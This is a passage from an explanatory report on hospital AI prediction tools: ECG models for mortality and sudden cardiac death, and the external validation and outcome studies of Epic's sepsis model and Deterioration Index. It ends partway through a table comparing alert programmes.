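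The closest comparison with the mortality alert is a trial in 13,631 hospital patients by Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*. Ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, and a low value means the heart is pumping weakly. That trial's alert raised new diagnoses of low ejection fraction from 1.1% of patients to 1.5% without increasing the number of echocardiograms. But 4.3% of patients died within 30 days with the alert and 4.5% without it, a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17).

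This result is compatible with the mortality trial, because drugs for a weak heart may need longer than 30 days to prevent deaths, and the network was used to select patients for a different reason. It shows that an alert can improve diagnosis without a measurable short-term effect on survival. Taj and colleagues rated this trial at high risk of bias, largely because the researchers had changed the main outcome and follow-up period and updated the registry only after collecting the data. The researchers had originally registered a 90-day study of more severe cases, with a target of 84,000 patients.

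### No repeat outside Taiwan

Nobody appears to have repeated the mortality trial. Taj and colleagues searched five databases through May 2026 for studies of AI systems tested in live use in internal medicine. Of the six randomized trials they found, only the Taiwanese one had mortality as its primary outcome.

A trial in another country could turn out differently because the network may be less accurate there. In Lin and colleagues' review, the group's mortality model predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 0.894 at its home hospital and 0.858 at another hospital. In two Brazilian datasets, the AUROC was only about 0.69. Those tests covered two and five years, and more distant deaths are harder to predict, so geography may explain only part of the drop. With the same threshold, the model wrongly flagged 2.6% of the patients who survived the year at its home hospital and 17.4% of survivors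 in the two-year Brazilian dataset. The higher rate would mean far more unnecessary messages for doctors to check.

Merschel reported that 14 military hospitals in Taiwan were using the system by November 2023, before the full results appeared in a journal. Introducing it at those hospitals in random order would have provided a second test at little extra cost.

Other groups are still measuring how well their models predict. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Serial Electrocardiograms for Prediction of All-Cause Mortality* (Tsaban, Harari and colleagues, 2026) describes an Israeli model developed on stored records from 2014 to 2019. Tundra Space's *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis System for One-Year Mortality Risk Prediction* lists an observational study of a different Taiwanese model, with 461,982 participants. DecenTrialz's *Proactive Risk Evaluation for Cardiac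 Implantable Electronic Device Strategy Using AI ECG* lists an 11,492-patient trial at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei, where the group works. That trial was due to finish in October 2026, but it concerns implanted heart devices such as pacemakers.

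## A sudden-death signal found in routine ECGs

The Taiwanese mortality alert flagged patients at high risk of dying but did not indicate the likely cause. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict sudden cardiac death, an unexpected death from a heart problem, usually within an hour. In many cases the ventricles have gone into a very fast or chaotic rhythm, which an implanted defibrillator can detect and stop with a shock.

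The network estimates risk over the next year rather than the next few hours, so it is useful for choosing which patients need more tests or a device, but not for calling staff to a bedside.

### The limits of ejection fraction

Doctors decide who gets a preventive defibrillator mainly by ejection fraction, which reflects how strongly the heart pumps. They measure it with an echocardiogram. The Swedish study counted an ejection fraction of 35% or less as reduced. In Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, Obermeyer says that many people who die suddenly had a normal result or never had an echocardiogram.

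It also selects many people who turn out not to need a device. Obermeyer and Gossen put the cost of a defibrillator at $25,000 to $30,000 and say that two thirds never deliver a shock. The cardiologist Sumeet Chugh had already written in a 2017 commentary that preventive defibrillators had only modestly reduced sudden deaths, and he largely blamed the poor performance of ejection fraction.

### A network trained on death certificates

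The researchers collected 441,614 ECGs from one Swedish region and linked them to death certificates and health records. They used a standard 64-layer residual network, or ResNet, in which each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. This makes it practical to train many layers. Obermeyer told Scientific American that there was "nothing interesting" about the network and that the data were what mattered.

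*Nature* published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*, which describes how the system combines predictions of three things:

- sudden cardiac death, over periods from six months to two years
- death from other causes
- ejection fraction.

The second target presumably helps separate patients at risk of a fatal heart rhythm from those who are simply very ill. This matters because a defibrillator cannot prevent a death from cancer.

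The researchers split the data at random. They trained the network on 30% of it and used another 30% to check their results while they developed the analysis. Nobody on the team opened the remaining 40%. Once *Nature* was ready to go ahead, they planned to retrain the network on the first 60% and run it on the unopened data with no further changes. This guards against the common problem of researchers repeatedly adjusting a model until it happens to suit the data they are checking it on.

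Performance did not drop in the final test. The AUROC was 0.872, compared with 0.837 in the earlier results, perhaps because the network had twice as much training data. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the published results for 119,541 ECGs from 35,885 patients under 80:

| Marker | Share of sample at high risk | Sudden cardiac death within a year |
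|---|---|---|
| High-risk ECG | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| Reduced ejection fraction | 1.9% | 4.6% |

The two groups are similar in size, so the comparison is reasonably fair. They overlap little, since 86.1% of the high-risk ECG group had no known reduced ejection fraction.

The word "known" matters because most patients had never had their ejection fraction measured. In the earlier results, about half of the high-risk ECGs came from patients with no recorded ejection fraction. Some of these patients would probably have had a low value if tested, so the 86.1% partly reflects missing scans. But the ECG also adds information when doctors have a scan. Among patients with a normal ejection fraction, those with high-risk ECGs had a 6.4% yearly rate of sudden death, higher than the rate for patients with a reduced ejection fraction.

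Most sudden deaths still occur outside the high-risk group. In the earlier results, 0.52% of ECGs preceded a sudden death within a year. If the rate was the same in the final test, the share of these deaths that the network caught was:

(2.2% × 7.0%) ÷ 0.52% = 30%

The same calculation gives 17% for reduced ejection fraction. The network is a clear improvement, but at this threshold it would miss about seven in ten deaths, and 93% of the patients it flagged would not die suddenly in the following year.

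### Morphing a low-risk ECG into a high-risk one

A risk score does not show which features of the tracing produced it. Researchers often look for these features with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that most affect the output. For example, *Sudden cardiac arrest prediction* describes a different ECG model whose map showed that it relied mostly on the QRS complex, the sharp spike of each heartbeat. A cardiologist would want to know what was wrong with the spike, but the map looks much the same whether the spike is too wide, too small or an unusual shape.

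Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained a second neural network to draw ECGs. According to the podcast Code & Cure, it was a variational autoencoder. This type of network learns to compress each heartbeat into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the heartbeat from them. Small changes to the numbers then produce slightly different but still realistic heartbeats.

The researchers started with a real ECG from a low-risk patient and changed its code in small steps, each chosen to increase the risk predicted by the first network. In simplified form:

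new code = old code + step size × gradient of the predicted risk

The gradient gives the direction in which the predicted risk rises fastest. Rebuilding the ECG after each step in that direction produces a series of tracings that go gradually from low to high risk, and a cardiologist can see what changes between them.

Many of the changes were already familiar to cardiologists, but one was new to them. In high-risk tracings, the last part of the QRS complex was slurred, meaning the line came down from its peak less sharply. This was easiest to see in aVL, one of the 12 standard leads. One referee, reviewing the submitted version, described the change as a missing S wave, the dip that normally follows the peak.

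A morph shows what raises the network's score, which may not be what precedes death, so the researchers looked for the slurring in real ECGs. They measured how much the signal changed from one sample to the next (the first difference) and how much that change varied (the second difference). A slurred wave has smaller differences than a sharp one. Both measures predicted sudden death only slightly better than chance, each with an AUROC of 0.58 in lead aVL. In the 1.8% of ECGs that looked riskiest on these measures, the yearly rate of sudden death was about 1.5%, three times the average but far below the full network's 6.1% in the same data.

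The slurring is therefore only a small part of what the network uses. The researchers present it as a source of ideas about physiology, not as a replacement for the score. Their leading hypothesis is that scattered scar tissue, or fibrosis, disrupts the electrical signal as it crosses the heart muscle. Scientific American reports that MRI scans available for some high-risk patients showed subtle, diffuse scarring, but no biopsies have confirmed it.

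One referee was surprised that a single lead could matter so much and asked the researchers whether the finding held up when they repeated the experiment. The researchers replied that aVL consistently showed the most visible change over several runs. But when they measured the slurring in the other leads, most predicted sudden death about as well, so the signal seems to be spread across the heart.

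The same referee asked how well the network would do with one lead at a time. Twelve new networks, each trained on a single lead, had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.84 for all 12 leads together. In the group ranked at highest risk, the yearly rate of sudden death was 3.4% when the network used only lead I and 6.1% when it used all 12. Lead I is roughly what a smartwatch records, and Obermeyer has suggested that people could record ECGs for screening on a watch. The team describes the loss of accuracy on consumer devices as minor, but these results suggest that it could be substantial when identifying the patients at highest risk.

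### Patients in the United States and Taiwan

The researchers also tested the network outside Sweden without retraining it. Each test used a different event:

| Test data | Event | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish region | Sudden cardiac death, from death certificates | 0.872 |
| Large American health system | Ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation, from medical records | 0.822 |
| Taiwanese hospital registry | Cardiac arrest caused by an abnormal rhythm | 0.767 |

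One referee objected that these groups were too unlike the Swedish one to validate the network. The American records captured dangerous rhythms rather than deaths, and the Taiwanese data compared selected emergency patients who later had a cardiac arrest with others who did not. The referee suggested moving these results to the supplement or dropping them.

The researchers kept them in the main text, with clearer warnings. They argued that every measure of sudden cardiac death has faults, so a network that predicts several of these measures is more believable. Some cardiologists distrust death certificates but accept detailed reviews of individual arrests, which the Taiwanese registry provided. This is a fair defence of using different events, but because the events differ, the three AUROCs do not show how much accuracy the network loses in another country.

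The referee also noticed that, in the data then under review, the network predicted dangerous rhythms better in the United States (AUROC 0.792) than in Sweden (0.743), where it was trained. The researchers suggested two reasons. Swedish patients had a narrower range of predicted risks, which makes them harder to rank. American hospitals also receive higher payments for patients with these rhythms, so they have more reason to look for and record them. If a Swedish patient has an episode that nobody records, a correct prediction counts as a mistake. The researchers confirmed the narrower range of risks but could not test the second explanation, because Swedish records contained too few instances of heart monitoring.

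### Calibration and the choice of threshold

The researchers added calibration results in revision, after a referee asked for them. In Sweden, predicted and observed risks differed by an average of 0.1 percentage points. This gap is small, but the average risk was only 0.5%.

Calibration was worse for patients with a reduced ejection fraction. They died suddenly more often than the network predicted, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Ejection fraction therefore contains information that the ECG score does not, which is a reason to use the two together.

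Another referee asked how a new hospital would choose a threshold. The researchers had originally flagged the riskiest 1.8% of ECGs in each country, but a hospital can do this only after it has scored a large number of its own patients. In the revision, they used a fixed threshold of 4.0% predicted risk in every country, which they had set by comparison with death rates in earlier defibrillator trials.

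The fixed threshold flagged 5.4% of the Taiwanese ECGs and 22.6% of the American ones. Of the flagged American ECGs, 10.9% preceded a dangerous rhythm within a year. The researchers consider this a success because the flagged group was at high risk, but few hospitals could follow up more than a fifth of everyone who has an ECG. A stricter threshold would be more practical in the United States. Patient Care Online reports that 29.1% of the riskiest 2.2% there had a dangerous rhythm within a year, compared with 3.8% overall.

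### Is the slurred wave a known fault under another name?

A slurred wave in aVL often accompanies left axis deviation, in which the heart's overall electrical signal points further left than usual. A block in one branch of the heart's wiring can cause this deviation, which cardiologists already know how to recognise. A referee asked how much the new feature added.

The researchers put slurring and axis deviation into the same regression, along with heart rate and standard measurements of ECG intervals. In lead aVL, the first difference, one measure of slurring, predicted sudden death independently of the axis, and the two effects were about the same size. The second difference did not significantly predict sudden death in that lead, though it did predict dangerous rhythms. Slurring therefore seems to be more than a by-product of axis deviation, but the evidence depends partly on how researchers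 measure it.

Anyone with a collection of ECGs and patient outcomes can check this by calculating the two differences. Testing the full network is harder because the researchers have published their code but not the trained weights. They were unsure how European privacy law applies to a model built from patient data. A referee called the decision to withhold the weights disappointing. Without them, other researchers cannot run the trained network on their own patients or compare it directly with other models, such as the ECG model that UW Medicine described in May 2026.

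### Would a defibrillator help these patients?

Identifying people at risk of sudden death is useful only if a defibrillator would save them. In the Swedish data, recorded dangerous rhythms rose less steeply than sudden deaths among the highest-risk patients. One referee saw this as a possible sign that the network was flagging patients whose deaths a shock would not prevent.

The researchers replied that a patient who dies at home usually has no recording of the fatal rhythm. In a simulation, cutting heart monitoring by about 10% in the riskiest tenth of patients produced the same pattern. They also had some direct evidence that the network was specific to rhythm problems, since its AUROC for cardiac arrests with other causes was only 0.585 in the submitted version of the paper. The published paper mentions both explanations.

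To estimate the benefit of defibrillators, the researchers looked at patients who already had one. Their regression had this general form:

risk of death = a + b × high-risk ECG + c × defibrillator + d × (high-risk ECG and defibrillator)

Effect b accounts for the higher risk of patients with these ECGs, and c accounts for general differences between people with and without a device. The last effect, d, measures whether high-risk patients with a defibrillator die less often than would be expected from b and c alone. In the published results, their rate of sudden cardiac death was 54.4% lower than expected.

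If that figure were the device's true effect, giving defibrillators to 1,000 patients with high-risk ECGs would reduce sudden deaths in the first year from 70 to about 32, or one fewer death for every 26 devices. The devices would also keep working for years.

But doctors chose who got a defibrillator, and their reasons could distort the estimate. A referee noticed that in the submitted version, defibrillators seemed to increase sudden deaths while reducing deaths overall. The researchers explained that doctors implant the devices in people they expect to die suddenly, often because of risks that neither the ECG nor ejection fraction captures.

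The researchers noted that their method gives roughly the right answer for patients with a reduced ejection fraction, where randomized trials have measured the true effect. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate for the new group. Doctors usually implant defibrillators because of a low ejection fraction, so many of the high-risk patients with defibrillators were probably patients doctors already treat. A patient with a normal ejection fraction must have received a defibrillator for some other reason, such as an earlier dangerous rhythm, and may benefit more than a typical person with a high-risk ECG. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, also notes that the finding does not prove that the defibrillators caused the reduction.

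### A monitoring patch before any implant

In the next study, according to HospiMedica's *AI Detects Hidden ECG Marker of Sudden Cardiac Death* (2026), the researchers will run the network on ECGs that hospitals in Sweden, Taiwan and the United States already hold. They will notify patients with high-risk results and offer them a wearable patch that records the heart continuously. Doctors could then use the recording to help decide whether to consider a defibrillator.

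In December 2025, Obermeyer told Congress that his team was starting tests with Providence, a large American health system, and the International Heart Institute of Montana (*Obermeyer Written Testimony*, 2025). FOX 11 Los Angeles reported in June 2026 that this work was under way (*AI may spot deadly heart risk in a routine ECG*, 2026).

The patches could reveal undetected dangerous rhythms and would produce a more complete record than the Swedish hospitals had. But a clear recording would not prove that a patient was safe, because a fatal rhythm can start without earlier episodes. Monitoring alone also cannot show whether implanting more defibrillators would save lives. Chugh told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to select patients for the devices, and Obermeyer advises against getting a defibrillator because of a high-risk ECG alone.

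The researchers say randomized trials are needed. If the yearly rate of sudden death is 7% and a defibrillator halves it, a trial of about 1,300 patients would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. At the Swedish flagging rate, finding that many patients would require ECGs from about 60,000 people, and more if some patients declined an implant.

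## Epic's sepsis and deterioration models under outside testing

Most of the systems described so far run in a few hospitals or only on stored data. Epic Systems, an American company, sells patient record software to many hospitals and supplies its own risk models with it. According to Edelson and colleagues, hospitals using Epic had 48% of American acute care beds in 2022. Two of Epic's models, the Epic Sepsis Model and the Epic Deterioration Index, spread to hundreds of hospitals before independent researchers had published adequate tests of them.

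### What is known of the two models

Both models recalculate each patient's score every 15 minutes from the hospital's own records, so a hospital that already uses Epic needs no new sensors. According to Edelson and colleagues, Epic also gives hospitals incentives to use its models.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is a penalized logistic regression. It resembles HeRO's equation, but the fitting method penalizes large weights, which makes the model less likely to rely on chance patterns. Epic built it on about 405,000 patient encounters. According to Healthcare Innovation, these took place in three health systems from 2013 to 2015. The model's inputs include antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection.

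The Deterioration Index is an ordinal logistic regression, a form used for outcomes with a natural order, such as mild, moderate and severe. It turns 31 measurements, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. Epic has not published its development study. The US Food and Drug Administration considers such software a medical device, but had cleared only two of these scores, eCART and the Rothman Index, when Edelson and colleagues wrote in 2024.

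### The sepsis model at the University of Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the first sepsis model against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. Their published totals give this breakdown:

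| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case.

That calculation assumes one assessment per patient. If staff reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, the study found, they would need 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021). Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said they were getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

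In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between the two AUROCs. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that test by flagging sepsis that doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used clinical criteria for sepsis and ignored alerts that came after a clinician intervened. Singh called Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, but did not call its analysis wrong.

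In outside tests, the first version of Epic's sepsis model had AUROCs ranging from 0.47, which is below Michigan's result and slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to figures cited by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A later comparison, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that this version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

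### Epic's reply

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's objection that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses.

A higher threshold would produce fewer false alerts, but it would miss more than the 67% of cases the model already missed, and the AUROC would still be 0.63.

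Epic's better argument concerns 183 flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. An alert could help these patients most, but overall sensitivity counts them the same as any other patient with sepsis. However, they made up only one in 38 flagged patients, so nurses and doctors would have had to keep taking the alerts seriously despite 37 other flagged patients for each one in this group.

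### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses 66 features and gradient-boosted decision trees, the same method as circEWS. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also changed its training definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, a research standard that requires both a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction.

Three studies from 2026 tested this version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed its live use in four health systems. Wong and Singh also worked on the 2021 study. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) ran it silently in nine Massachusetts hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues also tested it silently, in three hospitals around Boston, but without local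 retraining.

| Study | Hospital encounters | AUROC per encounter | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

In four health systems, the new version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the old one at every site. The old version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and at 60% sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

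The new AUROCs still make the models look better than they are, partly because of which patients were studied. Of the encounters that Dutta and colleagues analysed, 68% were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Including these visits raises the AUROC by adding easy comparisons, such as ranking someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia, which doctors can make without a model. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

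The AUROC also depends on how sepsis is defined. With the same scores, Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.94 using criteria based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 using criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Some of the accuracy may still come from doctors' suspicions. When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, the AUROC was again 0.75. But the area under the precision-recall curve rose, so the mix of patients had probably changed too. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a much smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they required the prediction to come before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

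Tuttle and colleagues measured how much accuracy Epic's sepsis model loses when evaluated hour by hour, as staff receive its scores, instead of once per stay. For each hour of the stay, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when they counted each patient once.

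Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce alarm fatigue, lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Under this rule, a false alert could block a correct one later in the eight-hour window.

Wong, Currey and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local retraining may explain part of the difference, and the method of averaging probably matters too. Most sepsis in the Boston study began within 12 hours of arrival, when scores also tended to be high. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so this general pattern did not raise the model's AUROC.

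A hospital cannot just copy another's threshold. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that a prediction would not have helped.

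None of these studies measured whether the revised model saves lives. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### The Deterioration Index against NEWS and eCART

Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on the same patients: Epic's deterioration model, eCARTv5, the two versions of the National Early Warning Score, the proprietary Rothman Index and the older Modified Early Warning Score. The last two columns use each score's medium-risk threshold.

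| Score | Type | AUROC | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | Learned model | 0.895 | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| NEWS2 | Point score | 0.831 | 29.5% | 82.2% |
| NEWS | Point score | 0.829 | 31.8% | 84.2% |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary computer score | 0.828 | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Learned model | 0.808 | 33.5% | 82.0% |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Point score | 0.757 | 36.3% | 82.6% |

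(The article's summary gives 0.831 as the AUROC of NEWS, but in the full results that figure belongs to NEWS2.)

Epic's deterioration index flagged 47,710 more stays than eCART but caught 304 fewer deteriorations. It also did slightly worse than NEWS, a free point score, so a machine learning model does not necessarily outperform a simpler one.

Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead to its boosted trees and its many inputs, particularly those that describe trends. Two of its most heavily weighted inputs are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, and none of the other five scores uses either. Trends can also prevent false alerts about patients whose readings are always abnormal, such as those with long-standing atrial fibrillation.

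At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART, 8 for NEWS and 1 for Epic's index. These figures partly reflect differences in sensitivity, because the researchers counted each missed event as zero hours of warning. Epic's index missed 46% of events at that threshold, so its median would have been low even if its successful warnings had come early.

Edelson and Churpek, two of the researchers, had a financial interest in the result because they hold a patent on eCART that earns royalties. Edelson also owns shares in AgileMD, the company that sells it. Staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, while the researchers calculated the others afterwards. A visible score could look worse if staff prevented the events it predicted, or better if a high score prompted a transfer to intensive care. The ranking was similar in hospitals that sent the scores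 to nurses' phones and those that did not, which makes a large distortion less likely.

In other studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, Epic's index instead appeared to do better than NEWS. The Vanderbilt study counted rapid response calls as deterioration, which Edelson and colleagues suggest could favour the index if staff made those calls because of a high index score.

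### A Danish comparison by number of deaths identified

A hospital cannot tell from a 0.06 difference in AUROC how many more patients it would identify. *Complex models, marginal benefits* estimates this from 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023. It compares how well NEWS and a boosted-tree model predict death within 24 hours. The boosted-tree model also uses laboratory results, age, sex and medical history. The analysis weights patients to reduce bias that arises when treatment prevents a predicted death.

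The AUROC was 0.932 for the learned model and 0.902 for NEWS. The researchers then calculated net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alerts from the number of true ones:

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ patients) − (false alerts ÷ patients) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here t is the lowest risk at which staff would want an alert. If t is 5%, they accept 19 false alerts for each true one, so each false alert counts as one nineteenth of a true one and is subtracted from the total. A model that produces 40 true and 380 false alerts among 10,000 patients therefore has a net benefit of 40 − 380/19, or 20 per 10,000.

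At best, the learned model's net benefit was 1.8 deaths identified per 10,000 patients higher than that of NEWS. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, reports the figures from the version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which analysed slightly fewer admissions:

| Patients | Extra deaths identified per 10,000 by the learned model, compared with NEWS |
|---|---|
| All | 1.9 |
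| NEWS of 0 to 4 | 0.9 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 78.1 |

The gain in the high-risk group is about one extra death identified for every 128 patients. Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable. This would save effort, but these patients already qualify for an emergency review under NEWS2, so a model would mainly help staff decide whom to see first.

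The overall gain is also small because few patients die within a day and NEWS already identifies many of those who do, which leaves few more for any model to find. The gain might be larger for transfers to intensive care, the most common event in Edelson and colleagues' comparison. Yesil's title overstates the finding in another way, because the study measured how many deaths each score identified, not whether any patient was helped.

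Adding age and sex achieved part of the gain. A version of NEWS with age and sex but without blood pressure or temperature had an AUROC of 0.908, higher than the full score's. Without age and sex, this reduced version performed almost the same as the full score in low-risk patients but identified 60.2 fewer deaths per 10,000 in the high-risk group.

### Stanford patients on either side of the threshold

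Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied whether alerts from Epic's index changed what happened to patients. Stanford Hospital introduced the alerts on four general medical units in 2021. When a score reached 65, the patient's nurse and doctor both received a message telling them to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps.

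Gallo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold of 65. Comparing all patients who triggered an alert with all those who did not wouldn't isolate the alert's effect, because the first group was sicker. A patient whose score peaks at 65.2 is almost the same as one whose score peaks at 64.8, and small errors in a blood pressure reading could have put either on the other side of the threshold. Only the first patient's team gets an alert, so any jump in outcomes at 65 is probably an effect of the alert and the response to it.

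To measure the jump, the researchers fitted a straight line on each side of the threshold, giving more weight to patients close to it:

risk = a + b × (score − 65) + c × alert + d × alert × (score − 65)

"Alert" is 1 for scores of 65 or more and 0 otherwise. The terms b and d allow risk to rise with the score at different rates below and above 65, and c is the jump at 65.

The main outcome was a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest. Among about 960 patients within seven points of the threshold of 65, the risk was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Age and existing illness did not jump at the threshold, and neither did outcomes before the programme started, which supports the design. But the estimate is imprecise, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included patients more than nine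 points from the threshold.

There was no clear effect on deaths. The estimated difference was 0.4 percentage points, and the data were compatible with anything from a 6.4-point decrease to a 5.6-point increase.

Fewer rapid response calls may not mean less deterioration, because a doctor and nurse who are already meeting about a patient have less need to call another team. The result also applies only to patients with scores near 65. A patient who scores 90 may be so visibly ill that an alert adds nothing.

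### Fewer deaths in 11 New Jersey hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sent its alerts directly to rapid response teams. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 of the group's hospitals. Deaths fell from 23.1% before the alerts to 18.6% after. Rapid response teams saw patients in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The programme was meant to increase rapid response calls, which Stanford had counted as a bad outcome.

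The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences in risk between the two groups of patients, so part of the unadjusted improvement came from treating patients who were less ill to begin with. An 18% fall from the original odds would mean a death rate of about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients.

In the same years, the group also trained its staff and added alerts inside the record system. Becker's Hospital Review reports that it was still installing Epic's record software and expected to finish in October 2024. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* mentions a new sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths. Any of these changes could have lowered mortality, and a before-and-after study cannot separate their effects.

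The way the study selected patients could also affect the death rate. If staff began to measure vital signs more often, the index would detect more brief abnormalities, and more moderately ill people would count as high-risk. The death rate in the high-risk group would then fall even if nobody's chance of survival had changed. Adjusting for risk may not fully remove this effect.

The extra team visits alone are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. They reached about 12 more patients in every 100, so they would have had to save more than a quarter of those patients to prevent 3.3 deaths per 100. Earlier visits to patients the teams would have seen anyway and the other changes could each account for some of the difference. The researchers credit the whole package. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm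 itself.

eCART has evidence of a similar kind. Edelson and colleagues cite a study in several hospitals in which high-risk patients were less likely to die after staff began using an earlier version. Transfers to intensive care also became more frequent and came sooner, which at least suggests that the score changed care.

### How a mediocre predictor can help

Stanford chose its threshold of 65 after a local test in which about 20% of alerts were right and the alerts caught about 20% of events. A programme with such a weak predictor could still help, because its benefit depends on several steps:

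patients helped = deteriorating patients staff have overlooked × share the model flags × share who get a prompt response × share for whom the response works

Suppose staff have overlooked 40 deteriorating patients, and treatment works for a quarter of those they reach in time. A mediocre model flags 20 of the 40, and its alerts go to a team that responds to every alert, so five patients benefit. A better model flags 32, but its alerts go to busy nurses who act on one in four alerts, so eight patients get a response and two benefit.

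The response was the weak step in the MERIT trial, where staff called the emergency team for only a minority of the patients who met the criteria. In New Jersey, the software notified the team directly, so a ward nurse did not have to decide whether to call. False alerts are also easier to tolerate when they go to a team whose job is to check on patients.

The New Jersey result likewise does not show that the programme needed Epic's index. The programme could have alerted the same teams at a NEWS of 7, and neither outcome study compared the index with NEWS. A more accurate model would still be useful because it would reduce staff workload. Based on Edelson and colleagues' figures, a hospital that switched from Epic's index to eCART at the medium-risk threshold would catch about as many deteriorations while flagging 39% fewer stays.

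## Whether clinicians act on a warning: four hospital programmes

RWJBarnabas sent Epic's alerts straight to its rapid response teams. A hospital can also send warnings to nurses in another building, to the patient's own doctor or to everyone on the ward, and it can require a response or leave it optional. Four programmes made these choices differently:

| Programme | Who gets the warning | What they are expected to do | How researchers measured the effect |
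|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor (Kaiser Permanente, California) | A remote nurse, who contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse | Follow a set procedure | Staggered introduction at 19 hospitals |
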